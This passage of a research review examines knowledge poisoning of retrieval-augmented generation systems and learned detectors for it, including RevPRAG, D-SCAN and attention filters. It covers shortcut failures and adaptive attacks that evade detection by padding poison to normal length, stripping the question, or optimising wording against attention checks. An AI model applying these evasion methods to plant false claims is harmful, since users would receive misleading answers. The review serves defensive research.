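| HotpotQA | questions needing several facts | 28.6% |
| MS-MARCO | web search questions | 20.9% |
| FiQA | finance | 18.0% |
| NQ | general facts | 8.2% |

The average success rate is 27.5%, far below the 86–92% in the original paper. Part of the gap must come from how Yu and colleagues counted successes. They had a language model decide whether each answer endorsed the false claim, and its verdicts matched human annotators' on 98 of 100 answers. Their system also gave the answering model ten documents, compared with three chunks in the original tests.

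The model's own knowledge probably matters too. In one MS-MARCO example, the model answered correctly despite the poison. Specialised scientific claims are harder to check from memory, which would fit the high success rate on SciFact. In a separate comparison on the same NQ questions, the attack succeeded on 38% with GPT-4o and 4% with DeepSeek-Chat. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it follows instructions more closely.

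The comparison with the original paper is loose because Yu and colleagues don't say clearly whether they used the original generator, and a weaker imitation would also produce lower rates. Their account of the set-up also varies, with one poisoned document per question in the main test but nearly half of the retrieved documents poisoned in a test of retrieval depth.

The results on SciFact depended on what the researchers measured. With one poisoned document in the context, 98% of answers cited it in the citation count, while 62% endorsed the false claim in the main test.

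## What do learned detectors use instead of patterns?

A learned detector derives its decision rule from clean and poisoned examples. Researchers measure several features of each example, and a training program finds the best way to combine those features. The features can describe a passage's text or come from inside a language model as it processes the passage. Researchers have published several such detectors since 2024, but neither the CPA-RAG paper nor the Confundo paper tested its attack against one.

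### The case for fitting the rule to data

Choosing a threshold by hand can be difficult. FilterRAG, one of the five filters in the InceptionRAG tests, removes passages that are unusually dense with words from the question and its answer. Its designers, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, tried five thresholds on a poisoned MS-MARCO store in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). At 0.2, GPT-4 answered 84% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62% at 0.1, where the filter also removed many clean passages, and to 76% at 0.3, where more poisoned passages got through. The designers argue that a model which combines several features depends less on choosing one threshold correctly.

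Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) point out in *RevPRAG* that an operator can also update a learned detector for a new attack by collecting examples and training on them. Someone must first notice the attack and find enough examples. The operator could instead add a phrase to a list, but training doesn't require them to work out what the new passages have in common.

An attacker can change any of the wording in a poisoned passage but doesn't directly set the numbers that a language model computes while processing it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, argue that these numbers can reveal a poisoned passage even when its text looks ordinary, because the passage still has to change the model's answer.

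Trained classifiers may also need more than the text itself. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on layered defences, states that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures". Mu and colleagues similarly describe stealthy poison as very hard to stop with rules or anomaly detection, and this criticism applies to some of the detectors below, which are anomaly detectors.

Giri and colleagues regard their Evaluation Agent's 40% recall on mixed poison as a limit of surface signals that tuning would not remove. None of the 125 similar weight combinations they tried did better than the original. For future work, they suggest checking claims against an outside source such as Wikidata, optimising the weights and thresholds for each deployment, and testing optimised poison. They don't mention CPA-RAG or Confundo, and they don't propose replacing the rules with a trained classifier.

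### Classifying passages by their text

ML-FilterRAG is the trained version of FilterRAG. For each retrieved passage, a small language model reads the user's question and that passage alone, and writes an answer. The program then looks for words in the passage that resemble words in the question or in this answer, and calculates the frequency density:

density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

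For the poisoned passage "The Varnholt Clock Museum opened in 1874," the small model answers "1874". Every word except "in" matches the question or the answer, so the density is 6/7, or 0.86. A 100-word chunk from the museum's history page, with 70 different words and 12 matches, would score 0.17, below FilterRAG's usual threshold of 0.2, and pass. But the true sentence "The Varnholt Clock Museum opened in 1911" would also score 0.86, so the measure penalises short, focused passages whether true or false.

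ML-FilterRAG adds three features: the raw count of matching words, the probability the small model assigned to its answer, and a perplexity score. A classifier made of many decision trees uses all four features to label the passage as poisoned or clean. The operator doesn't need access to the model that answers users.

Edemacu and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three datasets. They started with the five poisoned passages per question that Zou and colleagues had released, and had GPT-4o write five more in the same style. They trained on half of these, along with an equal number of clean texts, and tested on the rest. The training and test passages therefore concern the same questions and false answers, and use the same attack.

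The classifiers labelled 98% of test passages correctly on HotpotQA, 97% on NQ and 85% on MS-MARCO. The paper doesn't separate missed poison from false alarms. In a test of the whole system, the retriever returned two poisoned and two clean passages, and the filter passed on up to two of them. The table gives the share of poison in the final context and the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly.

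| Dataset | Poison left by FilterRAG | Poison left by ML-FilterRAG | Correct, clean store | Correct, FilterRAG | Correct, ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0% | 1.5% | 90.7% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| MS-MARCO | 6.5% | 4.5% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| NQ | 1.0% | 3.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

Training did little to catch more poison, as the fixed threshold already removed nearly all of it and left less than the trained classifier, ML-FilterRAG, on two of the three datasets. But ML-FilterRAG seemed to discard fewer clean passages on HotpotQA and NQ, which left GPT-4o with better material. Its attack success rate was 3–9%, close to the 2–9% measured with no poison in the store.

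The small model has to answer once for every retrieved passage before the main model can start. Edemacu and colleagues left measuring this overhead to future work. The filter is also less effective with a weaker small model. When they used Llama-2 instead of Llama-3 on MS-MARCO, the share of poison in the context rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

### Classifying a model's activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RevPRAG uses the activations from all layers at the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the retrieved passages and the question but has not yet written any of its answer.

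To build the training data, Tan and colleagues took 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and poisoned the context for half of them. They recorded the model's activations when it answered correctly from accurate text and when it gave the attacker's answer from poisoned text. They used 70% of the examples for training, 20% for testing and 10% as a reference set.

A neural network then learns to turn each set of activations into a point, so that examples of the same class lie close together. Training works on three examples at a time and reduces this loss:

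L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here a and p are two examples of the same class, n is an example of the other class, d is the distance between two examples' points, and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when n is at least m farther from a than p is. The detector gives each new answer the label of the nearest of about 100 labelled reference examples.

RevPRAG therefore produces one verdict per answer and doesn't identify the passage responsible. It also needs the answering model's activations, so only the provider of a closed model such as GPT-4o could use it on that model.

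RevPRAG detected 97.0–99.9% of the poisoned answers produced by PoisonedRAG attacks across three datasets and five language models. The abstract gives a false-positive rate close to 1%, which fits most of the results on NQ and MS-MARCO, but on HotpotQA the rate was 6.1% with one Llama 2 model and 7.0% with another. When only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, RevPRAG still detected 97–99% of poisoned answers, with a false-positive rate of 2–5%.

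Tan and colleagues also used HotpotQA to test RevPRAG against two other attacks. GARAG makes small changes, such as typing errors, to genuine documents, and PRCAP swaps tokens to make a passage rank higher. RevPRAG caught 96–99% of the answers these attacks produced. The paper doesn't report training RevPRAG on one attack and testing it on another.

These rates don't cover cases where a language model gives a wrong answer without any poison, or the right answer despite it, because neither fits the two classes that Tan and colleagues collected. They measured the false-positive rate on correct answers, so it doesn't show how often RevPRAG would flag an ordinary mistake as poisoning.

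With Llama3-8B, a text classifier based on the language model RoBERTa caught 95–98% of the poison with 2–7% false positives. RevPRAG, which uses activations, did slightly better, catching 97–99% with 1–2% false positives. Much of this poison was evidently recognisable from its text, so the experiment gives little evidence of how activations would help detect poison that can't be recognised this way.

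In another test, the researchers added spelling and grammar errors to half of the clean texts, and RevPRAG's results barely changed. This shows that ordinary mistakes in clean texts don't trigger many false alarms. The test can't show whether the detector partly relies on the fluency of generated poison, because the errors make the clean texts less fluent and so less like the poison.

RevPRAG needs little computation. It classifies an answer in about 2 milliseconds, apparently not counting the language model's own computation, which the system has to do anyway. One pass through 1,000 training examples took about 20 seconds.

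#### Using the reranker instead

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a system that uses activations from the reranker and can therefore act before the language model writes an answer. The operator needs access only to the reranker, which can be an open model even if the answering model is closed.

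CEG-RAG uses multi-instance learning, which trains a detector on groups of examples. A group of retrieved chunks is labeled poisoned if at least one chunk in it is poisoned. To predict that label, the detector has to learn which chunks are responsible, so it can both classify the whole context and locate the suspect chunk. Unlike TrustRAG's first stage, CEG-RAG then replaces suspect chunks with others, so the context stays the same size.

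On MS-MARCO, NQ and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG recognised more than 85% of poisoned contexts and located more than 88.4% of poisoned chunks. It reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average. The abstract calls the false-positive rate very low but gives no figure, and it does not name the poisoning attack.

### Why influence might reveal a poisoned passage

RevPRAG rests on an observation: activations differ between correct and poisoned answers. Choudhary and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference:

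1. The system retrieves several passages, and the attacker controls only a few of them.
2. The other passages support the true answer.
3. The model gives the false answer anyway.
4. The few poisoned passages must therefore have influenced the answer more than the others did.
5. A detector that measures each passage's influence can find them.

The paper assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that the clean ones agree on the correct answer, and that at least two of them support it. It also assumes that the defender can read a model's internal signals and that the attacker is trying to change the content of the answer. Because of this last assumption, the argument might not cover the version of Confundo that makes answers more negative in tone.

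Whether the first two assumptions hold depends on the attack and the subject. In the standard test of PoisonedRAG, poisoned passages fill nearly the whole context, so there is no majority of clean passages for them to outweigh. The argument better fits attacks that add a single document, such as CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and Confundo.

It also works better for well-documented facts than for obscure ones. Suppose only one chunk in the store gives 1911 as the museum's opening year, and the other retrieved chunks describe the café and the architect. A model that correctly answers "1911" must rely heavily on that one chunk, which makes the true source look suspicious. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove the correct passage in such cases.

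Step 5 is the least certain, because nobody can measure a passage's influence directly. Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a substitute and don't claim that it measures cause and effect. They also note that a trace can exist even if a defender has no efficient way to find it.

### Reading attention

When a language model writes a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these attention weights control how much each one contributes to the computation. The model does this many times in parallel within each layer. The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* averages all of these weights into one table A, where A[i, j] is the attention from answer token i to input token j. Each passage z then gets a score:

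score(z) = Σ_i Σ_j A[i, j]

The first sum covers all tokens of the answer. The second covers the α tokens in the passage that received the most attention, with α set to 5, 10 or the number of tokens in the whole passage. Dividing each passage's result by the total for all passages gives its share.

The filter measures how unevenly the passages share the attention by calculating the variance of their percentage shares. If each of ten passages has 10%, the variance is 0. If one has 40% and the other nine split the rest equally, it is 100. The threshold is 26.2, which one passage would exceed with about a quarter of the attention if the others split the rest equally. Above the threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share, runs the model again and repeats the check. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an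 attacker could plant (one in ten in the main tests).

This filter uses a fixed threshold rather than a trained classifier. Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance on clean retrieved sets from one dataset with Llama 2 and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean. They used the same threshold with other models and datasets. If the clean values followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean sets would exceed it. They accept frequent false alarms because losing one clean passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. Accuracy without an attack fell by 4–6% on average.

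In the detection test, the method had to choose the poisoned set from two sets of passages for the same question, one clean and one poisoned. It was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The test included only successful attacks, which should leave the clearest traces.

The filter helped most where attacks had worked well without it. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 88% to 2–5%. The PoisonedRAG attack was much weaker here than in its original tests because the researchers planted only one passage among ten. On NQ with Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 5.8% of questions without the filter and 3.6–6.2% with it, depending on α.

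Passage length may account for some of the detection. To strengthen the PoisonedRAG attack, the researchers repeated the poisoned text within each passage, making the passages about twice as long as clean ones. A longer passage can receive more attention simply because it has more tokens. Averaged over the paper's 12 combinations of model and dataset, the filter identified the PoisonedRAG sets 82% of the time when it counted all tokens but only 67% when it counted the top five. Prompt-injection passages were no longer than clean ones, and the filter identified those sets 81% of the time with all tokens and 86% with the top five. The filter therefore detects something besides length, but the top-five results better indicate how well it detects fluent false claims.

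Operators of closed models can compute the attention with an open model instead. When Mistral-7B computed the attention in place of GPT-4o, the filter cut prompt injection's success rate on RealtimeQA from 33% to 5–7%. The filter requires extra computation because it runs the model again after reordering the passages by attention, and once more after removing a passage.

#### D-SCAN

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, do train a classifier on attention. They found that Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over clean documents but concentrated it on poisoned ones, a pattern they call attention collapse. Their detector, D-SCAN, divides the attention each document receives by the document's length, which removes the simple advantage of long passages. It then converts the results into shares w_k and calculates their entropy:

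H = −Σ w_k ln w_k

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Five documents with 20% each give 1.61, while one document with 60% and four with 10% each give 1.23. A linear classifier, which adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a fitted weight, combines this entropy with similar measures for documents and single tokens.

Ren and colleagues used three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They took five retrieved documents per question and, for the poisoned examples, replaced two of them with passages made with PoisonedRAG's method. The table gives the AUROC of D-SCAN and two of the detectors they compared it with.

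| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without training | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

The best results require the model to answer each question ten times, which takes too much computation for most live systems. With one answer per question, D-SCAN scored only 0.01–0.03 higher than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model used as a detector without training for the task. Using a language model this way was unreliable, though, since two larger Qwen models scored only 0.54–0.73.

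RevPRAG did much worse in Ren and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. Part of the gap may be because their tests included attacks that failed to change the answer, while RevPRAG's original data had only successful ones. Researchers promoting a rival method also have less reason to make an older one perform as well as it can.

D-SCAN detected poisoning even when the attack failed, though less well than when it succeeded. An operator could use these warnings to find and delete a poisoned passage before it misleads anyone. The paper proposes using attention to locate the passage but doesn't report how often this works. It also doesn't report a false-positive rate.

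Ren and colleagues attribute D-SCAN's performance mainly to the document-level measures. On HotpotQA, however, removing the token-level measures lowered the AUROC more (from 0.833 to 0.746) than removing the document-level measures did (to 0.798). The most important measures apparently vary by dataset.

### Learning what clean documents look like

Levi (2026) argues in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* that a detector trained on known poison may recognise only similar poison, just as network intrusion detectors trained on known attacks often miss new kinds. Levi's alternative needs no poisoned examples. It uses clean documents to learn what normal results look like and flags anything too different.

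The detector has a language model summarise the retrieved documents, and takes three measurements:

- how uncertain the model was about the words in its summary, based on the probabilities it gave them;
- the summary's embedding vector;
- the activations in the model's last layer.

It first does this for ten combinations of clean documents on the same subject. For the vectors and activations, it calculates the centre of the ten results and their usual distance from that centre. It then uses a statistical outlier test to check whether the summary of a new set of documents is unusual on any of the three measurements.

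Levi tested the method with Llama-3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, replacing one to three of the five documents with passages released with PoisonedRAG. The detector missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned sets, or 19.5%. It missed the same number when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary, so the operator doesn't have to guess which question the attacker has chosen.

The uncertainty score by itself flagged all 2,010 detected sets. The other two measurements also flagged most of these sets but no additional poisoned ones. This makes the method easier to use, because an operator can calculate the score without access to activations if the model's provider supplies token probabilities.

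Levi suggests that poison makes the model less certain because the documents contradict one another, but Ren and colleagues found that poisoned answers were more confident than clean ones and varied less across ten attempts. The number of poisoned documents and the way each study measured uncertainty could both help explain the difference. Levi's test flags unusual values in either direction, but a filter that looked only for uncertain answers would miss Ren and colleagues' poison.

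The study is preliminary, and Levi leaves a proper measurement of false positives to later work. False alarms could be common, because the outlier test uses a lenient 10% significance level and any one of three measurements can trigger it. Also, the clean sets for a question were different selections from the same documents. A legitimate new document, such as an article reporting that historians have corrected the museum's opening year, might change the summary as much as a poisoned one would.

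### Which poison did the researchers use?

None of these six papers names CPA-RAG or Confundo. RevPRAG first appeared before both attacks, but D-SCAN came out six months after Confundo.

| Detector | Trained on poison? | What it needs | Poison in the tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-FilterRAG | yes | passage text and a small language model | PoisonedRAG | no rate given |
| RevPRAG | yes | activations of the answering model | PoisonedRAG, GARAG, PRCAP | 0.1–7.5% |
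| CEG-RAG | yes | activations of the reranker | one attack, unnamed in the abstract | "very low" |
| Attention filter | no, threshold from clean sets | attention in the answering model or a stand-in | PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, Paradox, a misinformation attack, prompt injection | accuracy 4–6% lower without an attack |
| D-SCAN | yes | attention in the answering model | PoisonedRAG | no rate given |
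| Levi's detector | no, reference from clean sets | token probabilities, summary text, activations | PoisonedRAG | not yet measured |

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) calls poisoning detection "relatively underexplored" compared with other defences. Yu and colleagues tested Confundo-style poison, but their defence controls how information passes from the documents to the answer and is not a learned detector.

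At least five of the six detectors were tested on PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages. The black-box versions of these passages contain the question verbatim, and a trained detector could come to rely on that. Evaluations in this field also often omit false-positive rates. Of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave none for the threshold at which the defence would run.

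## Do learned detectors hold up on new poison and against an informed attacker?

A trained detector learns whatever best separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. That may be something no attacker can avoid, or it may be an accident of how the researchers built the examples. Suppose every poisoned passage about the Varnholt Clock Museum in a training set has about 40 words and every clean chunk has about 100. A detector that relies only on length will perfectly classify test passages built the same way. But it will miss a 100-word poisoned passage that gives 1874 and block a genuine 40-word notice about opening hours.

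Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Testing on examples kept out of training doesn't expose it, because those examples contain it too.

### Shortcuts in published tests

Kumar and Sahaym checked the papers, code and data behind 21 published evaluations of defences to find out how the researchers had built their poison.

| Poison used in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question word for word | 8 |
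| No question, but a telltale length or repetition | 5 |
| No question, other construction | 2 |
| Impossible to tell from what the researchers published | 6 |

The count of eight includes only evaluations with direct evidence that the passages contain the question. In three, the released code puts the question into every passage. Four papers state this in their text, and the last evaluation's released passages contain the question.

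Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three evaluations tested poisoned passages without the question, but reported only attack success at one fixed threshold.

D-SCAN, the classifier trained on attention, is the clearest case of a length shortcut. The poisoned passages in its data almost never contained the question, but word count alone reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that data, compared with 0.83–0.93 for D-SCAN itself.

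Ren and colleagues' test can't rule out that D-SCAN relies on length, and a rule that ignored the content could have matched or beaten their detector. The word-count result doesn't prove that D-SCAN takes this shortcut, though. Ren and colleagues divided each document's attention by its length, and D-SCAN judges a whole context, whereas the word count apparently separates single passages.

The survey also covers the attention filter, RevPRAG and FilterRAG, all described earlier. The attention filter's test passages repeated the poisoned text, and an appendix to the paper gives false-positive rates of 5–45% for it. For RevPRAG and FilterRAG, Kumar and Sahaym could not establish whether the poison contained the question.

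They propose that researchers report two numbers for any set of poisoned passages. Containment is the share of passages that include the target question word for word, and length overlap is the share whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean texts. For PoisonedRAG's attack, containment was 1.00 on all four of their collections, but length overlap was 1.00 on NQ, 0.91 on financial documents, and 0 on medical abstracts and legal contracts.

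They argue that if containment is 1.00 or the lengths barely overlap, near-perfect detection is no evidence that the detector uses anything else. The two numbers are more useful for flagging a suspect collection than for predicting a particular result. They predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

### The padding test

Kumar and Sahaym trained their own detector to see what happens when a shortcut disappears. It is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned. Its inputs include the passage's length, its overlap with the question, other word statistics, its embedding, and comparisons with the other retrieved passages. The system blocks a passage if the estimate is at least 0.5.

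On medical abstracts, the detector caught every poisoned passage and blocked no clean ones. The poisoned passages had a median length of 42 words, and all were outside the collection's normal length range.

The researchers then padded each poisoned passage to a normal length, leaving the false claim and the target question in place. They padded with ordinary prose, with the same prose after shuffling its words, and with invented words, because ordinary prose changes a passage's content as well as its length. Shuffling removes the coherent content but keeps the vocabulary, and invented words remove the vocabulary too.

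| Padding | Missed at the deployed threshold | AUROC | Missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Sentences from clean texts | 98.5% | 0.880 | 57.0% |
| The same sentences, words shuffled | 98.6% | 0.953 | 32.1% |
| Invented words | 97.4% | 0.999 | 0% |

With shuffled padding, the share of the added poison that reached the language model's context rose from 0% to 94%. The false-positive rate stayed at 0%, so an operator monitoring only false positives would not have noticed the change.

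Every padded poison passage still contained the question, and a simple rule that searched for it missed at most 0.1% of these passages. The trained detector had much the same information among its inputs but let nearly all of them through.

Shuffled padding is useful for a clean experiment, but a GPT-2 perplexity filter caught every passage that contained it, so a real attacker would more likely use ordinary sentences. The filter missed 36% of the passages padded that way, and the trained detector ranked such passages less accurately than those with shuffled padding. The row for clean sentences is therefore more relevant to an operator.

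Padding also worked against the first stage of TrustRAG, which isn't trained on poison and instead looks for groups of similar passages. This stage caught all of the medical poison before padding was added but missed 78–84% of it afterward, presumably because different padding in each passage made the five passages for one question look less alike.

### Why the ranking survives and the decision fails

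Padding can lower the scores of poisoned passages but still leave them above those of clean ones. Suppose a detector flags passages that score at least 0.5, and it gives poisoned passages 0.98 and clean ones 0.02. If padding lowers the poisoned passages to 0.10, the detector misses all of them, but the AUROC is still 1 because they all still score higher than the clean ones. A threshold of 0.05 would separate the two groups again.

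Kumar and Sahaym found the cause by retraining the detector without some of its inputs. They also trained a different kind of model, made of many decision trees, on all the inputs. The table gives miss rates at the deployed threshold, with AUROC in brackets, for medical passages padded with clean sentences.

| Detector | Padded, question kept | Padded, question removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all inputs | 98.6% (0.885) | 100% (0.483) |
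| Neural network without length | 20.4% (0.992) | 100% (0.671) |
| Neural network without question overlap | 99.2% (0.680) | 99.1% (0.398) |
| Decision trees, all inputs | 0% (1.000) | 100% (0.571) |

The network had learned to associate short passages with poison, so it treated a normal length as strong evidence that a passage was clean. Removing length from its inputs improved its ranking and decisions. The decision trees had the same inputs as the network and caught all the poison, so the network's failure on padded passages doesn't extend to trained detectors in general. But the trees succeeded only while the question was present. Once the researchers removed it as well, every version missed at least 99% of the poison.

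Recalibrating the detector can prevent some of the misses. The operator resets the threshold using the scores of known clean passages, which requires no examples of the new poison. On the passages that kept the question, this lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Accepting 5% false positives would lower the miss rate further, to 57%.

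On the passages without the question, the same repair changed the miss rate by only three points. The detector's ranking there was no better than chance, so any threshold that catches more poison also blocks a similar share of clean text. Kumar and Sahaym call this "signal collapse", and they call the repairable failure "calibration collapse". An operator needs labelled examples of the new poison to tell which has happened.

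Removing both cues weakened the attack, because the retriever returned only 18% of these medical passages for their target questions. The attacker did better by taking a real passage and changing only the target fact, much like the entity swaps that the Evaluation Agent missed. When these passages were matched in length to the clean texts, the detector missed all of them on the medical collection, and the retriever returned 96%. On NQ, the detector missed 95% and the retriever returned 86%. On legal contracts, the detector missed about half.

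Which shortcut the detector relies on also depends on the collection. Padding raised its miss rate by 98 percentage points on medical abstracts but by only 1 on financial documents. Removing the question raised it by 1 point on medical abstracts and 42 on financial documents. A researcher who tried only one of these changes on one collection could wrongly conclude that the detector was robust.

A threshold set using one language model can also work poorly with another. Choudhary and colleagues set the attention filter's threshold using Llama 2. At that threshold, the filter reduced the success rate of prompt injection on RealtimeQA from 27% to 2–3% when Mistral-7B wrote the answers. With a small DeepSeek-R1 model, it reduced the rate from 50% to 10–26%, depending on how many tokens per passage the filter counted. That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may spread its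 attention differently. The paper's figures don't show whether a new threshold would help.

### Attackers who know the detector

The tests so far change the poison without regard to how the detector responds, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps changing a passage until the detector accepts it.

Kumar and Sahaym simulated one such attacker against their own detector on NQ. The attacker removes the question from each poisoned document, matches the usual length, and then replaces words, using up to 500 queries per document to check whether each version passes the detector. The attacker sees only a yes or no, not the detector's scores or parameters. The detector passed 97.7% of the poisoned documents that were retrieved. Some planted documents were no longer retrieved after the changes, so 85% of all those planted reached the language model.

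A real attacker would need to know whether a document had reached the context, which is possible if the system lists its sources. Each attempt also requires changing a document in the store, so hundreds of edits to one page could expose the attacker.

The researchers then ran the same documents through other filters:

| Filter | Poison missed | Clean passages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's detector | 97.7% | 1.8% |
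| Near-duplicates | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| RAGuard | 89.7% | 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 36.8% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 6.9% | 48.7% |

TrustRAG caught most of the poison but blocked almost half of the clean passages. The attacker had adjusted the documents to evade only the trained detector, so the other filters could miss more poison in an attack aimed at them.

The attack's own contribution is harder to determine. According to the preprint, the original passages lacked the question, yet RAGuard missed only 16% of them. That is close to its 19% miss rate for passages with the question and far from its 76% for passages without it. Part of the increase may therefore come from removing the question rather than from the search for better wording.

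#### Attacks on attention

Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own attention filter by adapting two methods for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The search lowers the sum of two penalties, one for a low probability of the target answer and one for uneven attention across the passages. The two goals conflict because the words that state the false answer usually attract attention. Deleting them hides the passage but weakens the attack, so the search has to find substitutes that still imply the answer.

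The attack succeeded on up to 35% of questions, and on 20% in the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Ordinary attacks on a system with no filter succeed more often than this. Because of the computation required, the researchers tried only 20 questions per dataset. If 35% means 7 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%.

The attack took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question, about a thousand times as long as an ordinary attack. The attacker also needed full access to the language model and the exact text of the clean passages retrieved with the poison. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that attackers can hide the trace "only at a steep computational cost".

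Three hours of computing seriously hinders an attacker who wants to poison thousands of questions, but matters much less to one with a single valuable target. The need for access to the model and the clean passages seems more limiting, though it is easier to meet when the operator uses an open model, because the attacker can run a copy, and when the clean passages come from public pages.

An attacker can evade the filter much more easily by planting more passages, which breaks its assumption that most retrieved passages are clean. Several poisoned passages then attract attention, so the variance falls and the filter may remove nothing. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no defense can guarantee robustness in this case without an outside source of truth.

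#### Attacks on activations

Tan and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack on RevPRAG, which classifies a model's activations. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that publishing the code may lead to such attacks, and suggest adding more internal and external signals in response. The D-SCAN paper doesn't report an adaptive attack either. The high detection rates for both systems therefore apply to attackers who were not trying to evade them.

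RevPRAG's weaker results in Ren and colleagues' tests can't be attributed to new poison alone, because the tests also included attacks that had failed to change the answer.

#### How far the preprint's results reach

This section's strongest evidence against learned detectors comes from one preprint, by Kumar and Sahaym. They used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 texts each, one retriever and no reranker, and evaluated each combination on 40 questions. They built most of the poison from published templates, which may make it easier to detect. Their adaptive attacker did not use a language model to rewrite passages, so a stronger attacker could do better. They also did not test whether a detector can distinguish poison from a legitimate correction.

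The detector that failed badly is the researchers' own, and they don't recommend it as a defence. Its failure shows that a trained detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can be useless at its deployed threshold. The researchers didn't run RevPRAG or D-SCAN, so the results don't show that either would fail in the same way.

The preprint reports that a conference rejected an earlier version and that an audit of the code then found several errors, including a baseline fitted on the test data with the true labels. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all the earlier results and rebuilt the experiments.

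### When poison fills the context

Dahal and Xiong tested six detectors that learn a threshold from clean data alone. Each calculates one number from the retrieved passages, such as the gap between their retrieval scores or the spread of those scores. The researchers set each threshold on 500 clean questions so that about 1% would trigger a false alarm. When a detector raises an alarm, the system declines to answer.

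Two of the six worked well on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, but not with five. For the score-gap detector, the table shows how many answers containing the false target it stopped.

| Dataset and language model | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| NQ, Llama-3-8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
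| NQ, Mistral-7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

When only one of the five retrieved passages is poisoned, its retrieval score stands out from the other four. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, poison filled the whole context and the scores were again close together. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. Even at thresholds that allowed 20% false alarms, none of the six detectors stopped more than 4 of the 96 answers.

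One detector flagged contexts whose lowest retrieval score was unusually low. With five poisoned passages, its AUROC was 0, meaning that the lowest score in every poisoned context was higher than the lowest score in any clean one. Flagging unusually high values instead would have separated them perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong refused to reverse the rule after the fact because that would tune the detector to the attack they were testing. An operator could decide in advance to flag unusual values in both directions, but this would cause more false alarms or require a looser limit on each side.

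They also tried a new kind of poison, meant to produce a false answer only when the model combines the planted passage with a genuine one. The attack was weak and succeeded on 27 of 311 questions. The score-gap detector stopped 10 of the 27 false answers. When the system used a different retriever, the detector stopped none of 18.

### Prevented attacks and new errors

A filter that removes passages can also cause wrong answers. If it drops the chunk that gives 1911 and keeps the one that gives 1874, it has helped the attacker. To find such cases, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to every question, from clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They then calculated:

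N = P − J

P is the share of questions on which the defence changed a false target answer to something else, J is the share on which it introduced the target answer, and N is the net benefit. A report that counts only prevented attacks leaves out J.

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, their adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and then has the model resolve conflicts, removed the target from 20 of 100 answers and introduced it into 20 others. N was therefore 0, largely because any mention of the target counted. When the researchers read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

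When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11, although it had looked useless under the other measure. A prompt that only told the model to be cautious raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

The judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it often gave no definite verdict. It did not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct, so it is unknown how much the defence worsens answers for honest users. These defences are adaptations of the published systems and not trained detectors, but a learned filter that removes passages also needs to be tested for its effect on answers to ordinary questions.

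### How many alarms would be real?

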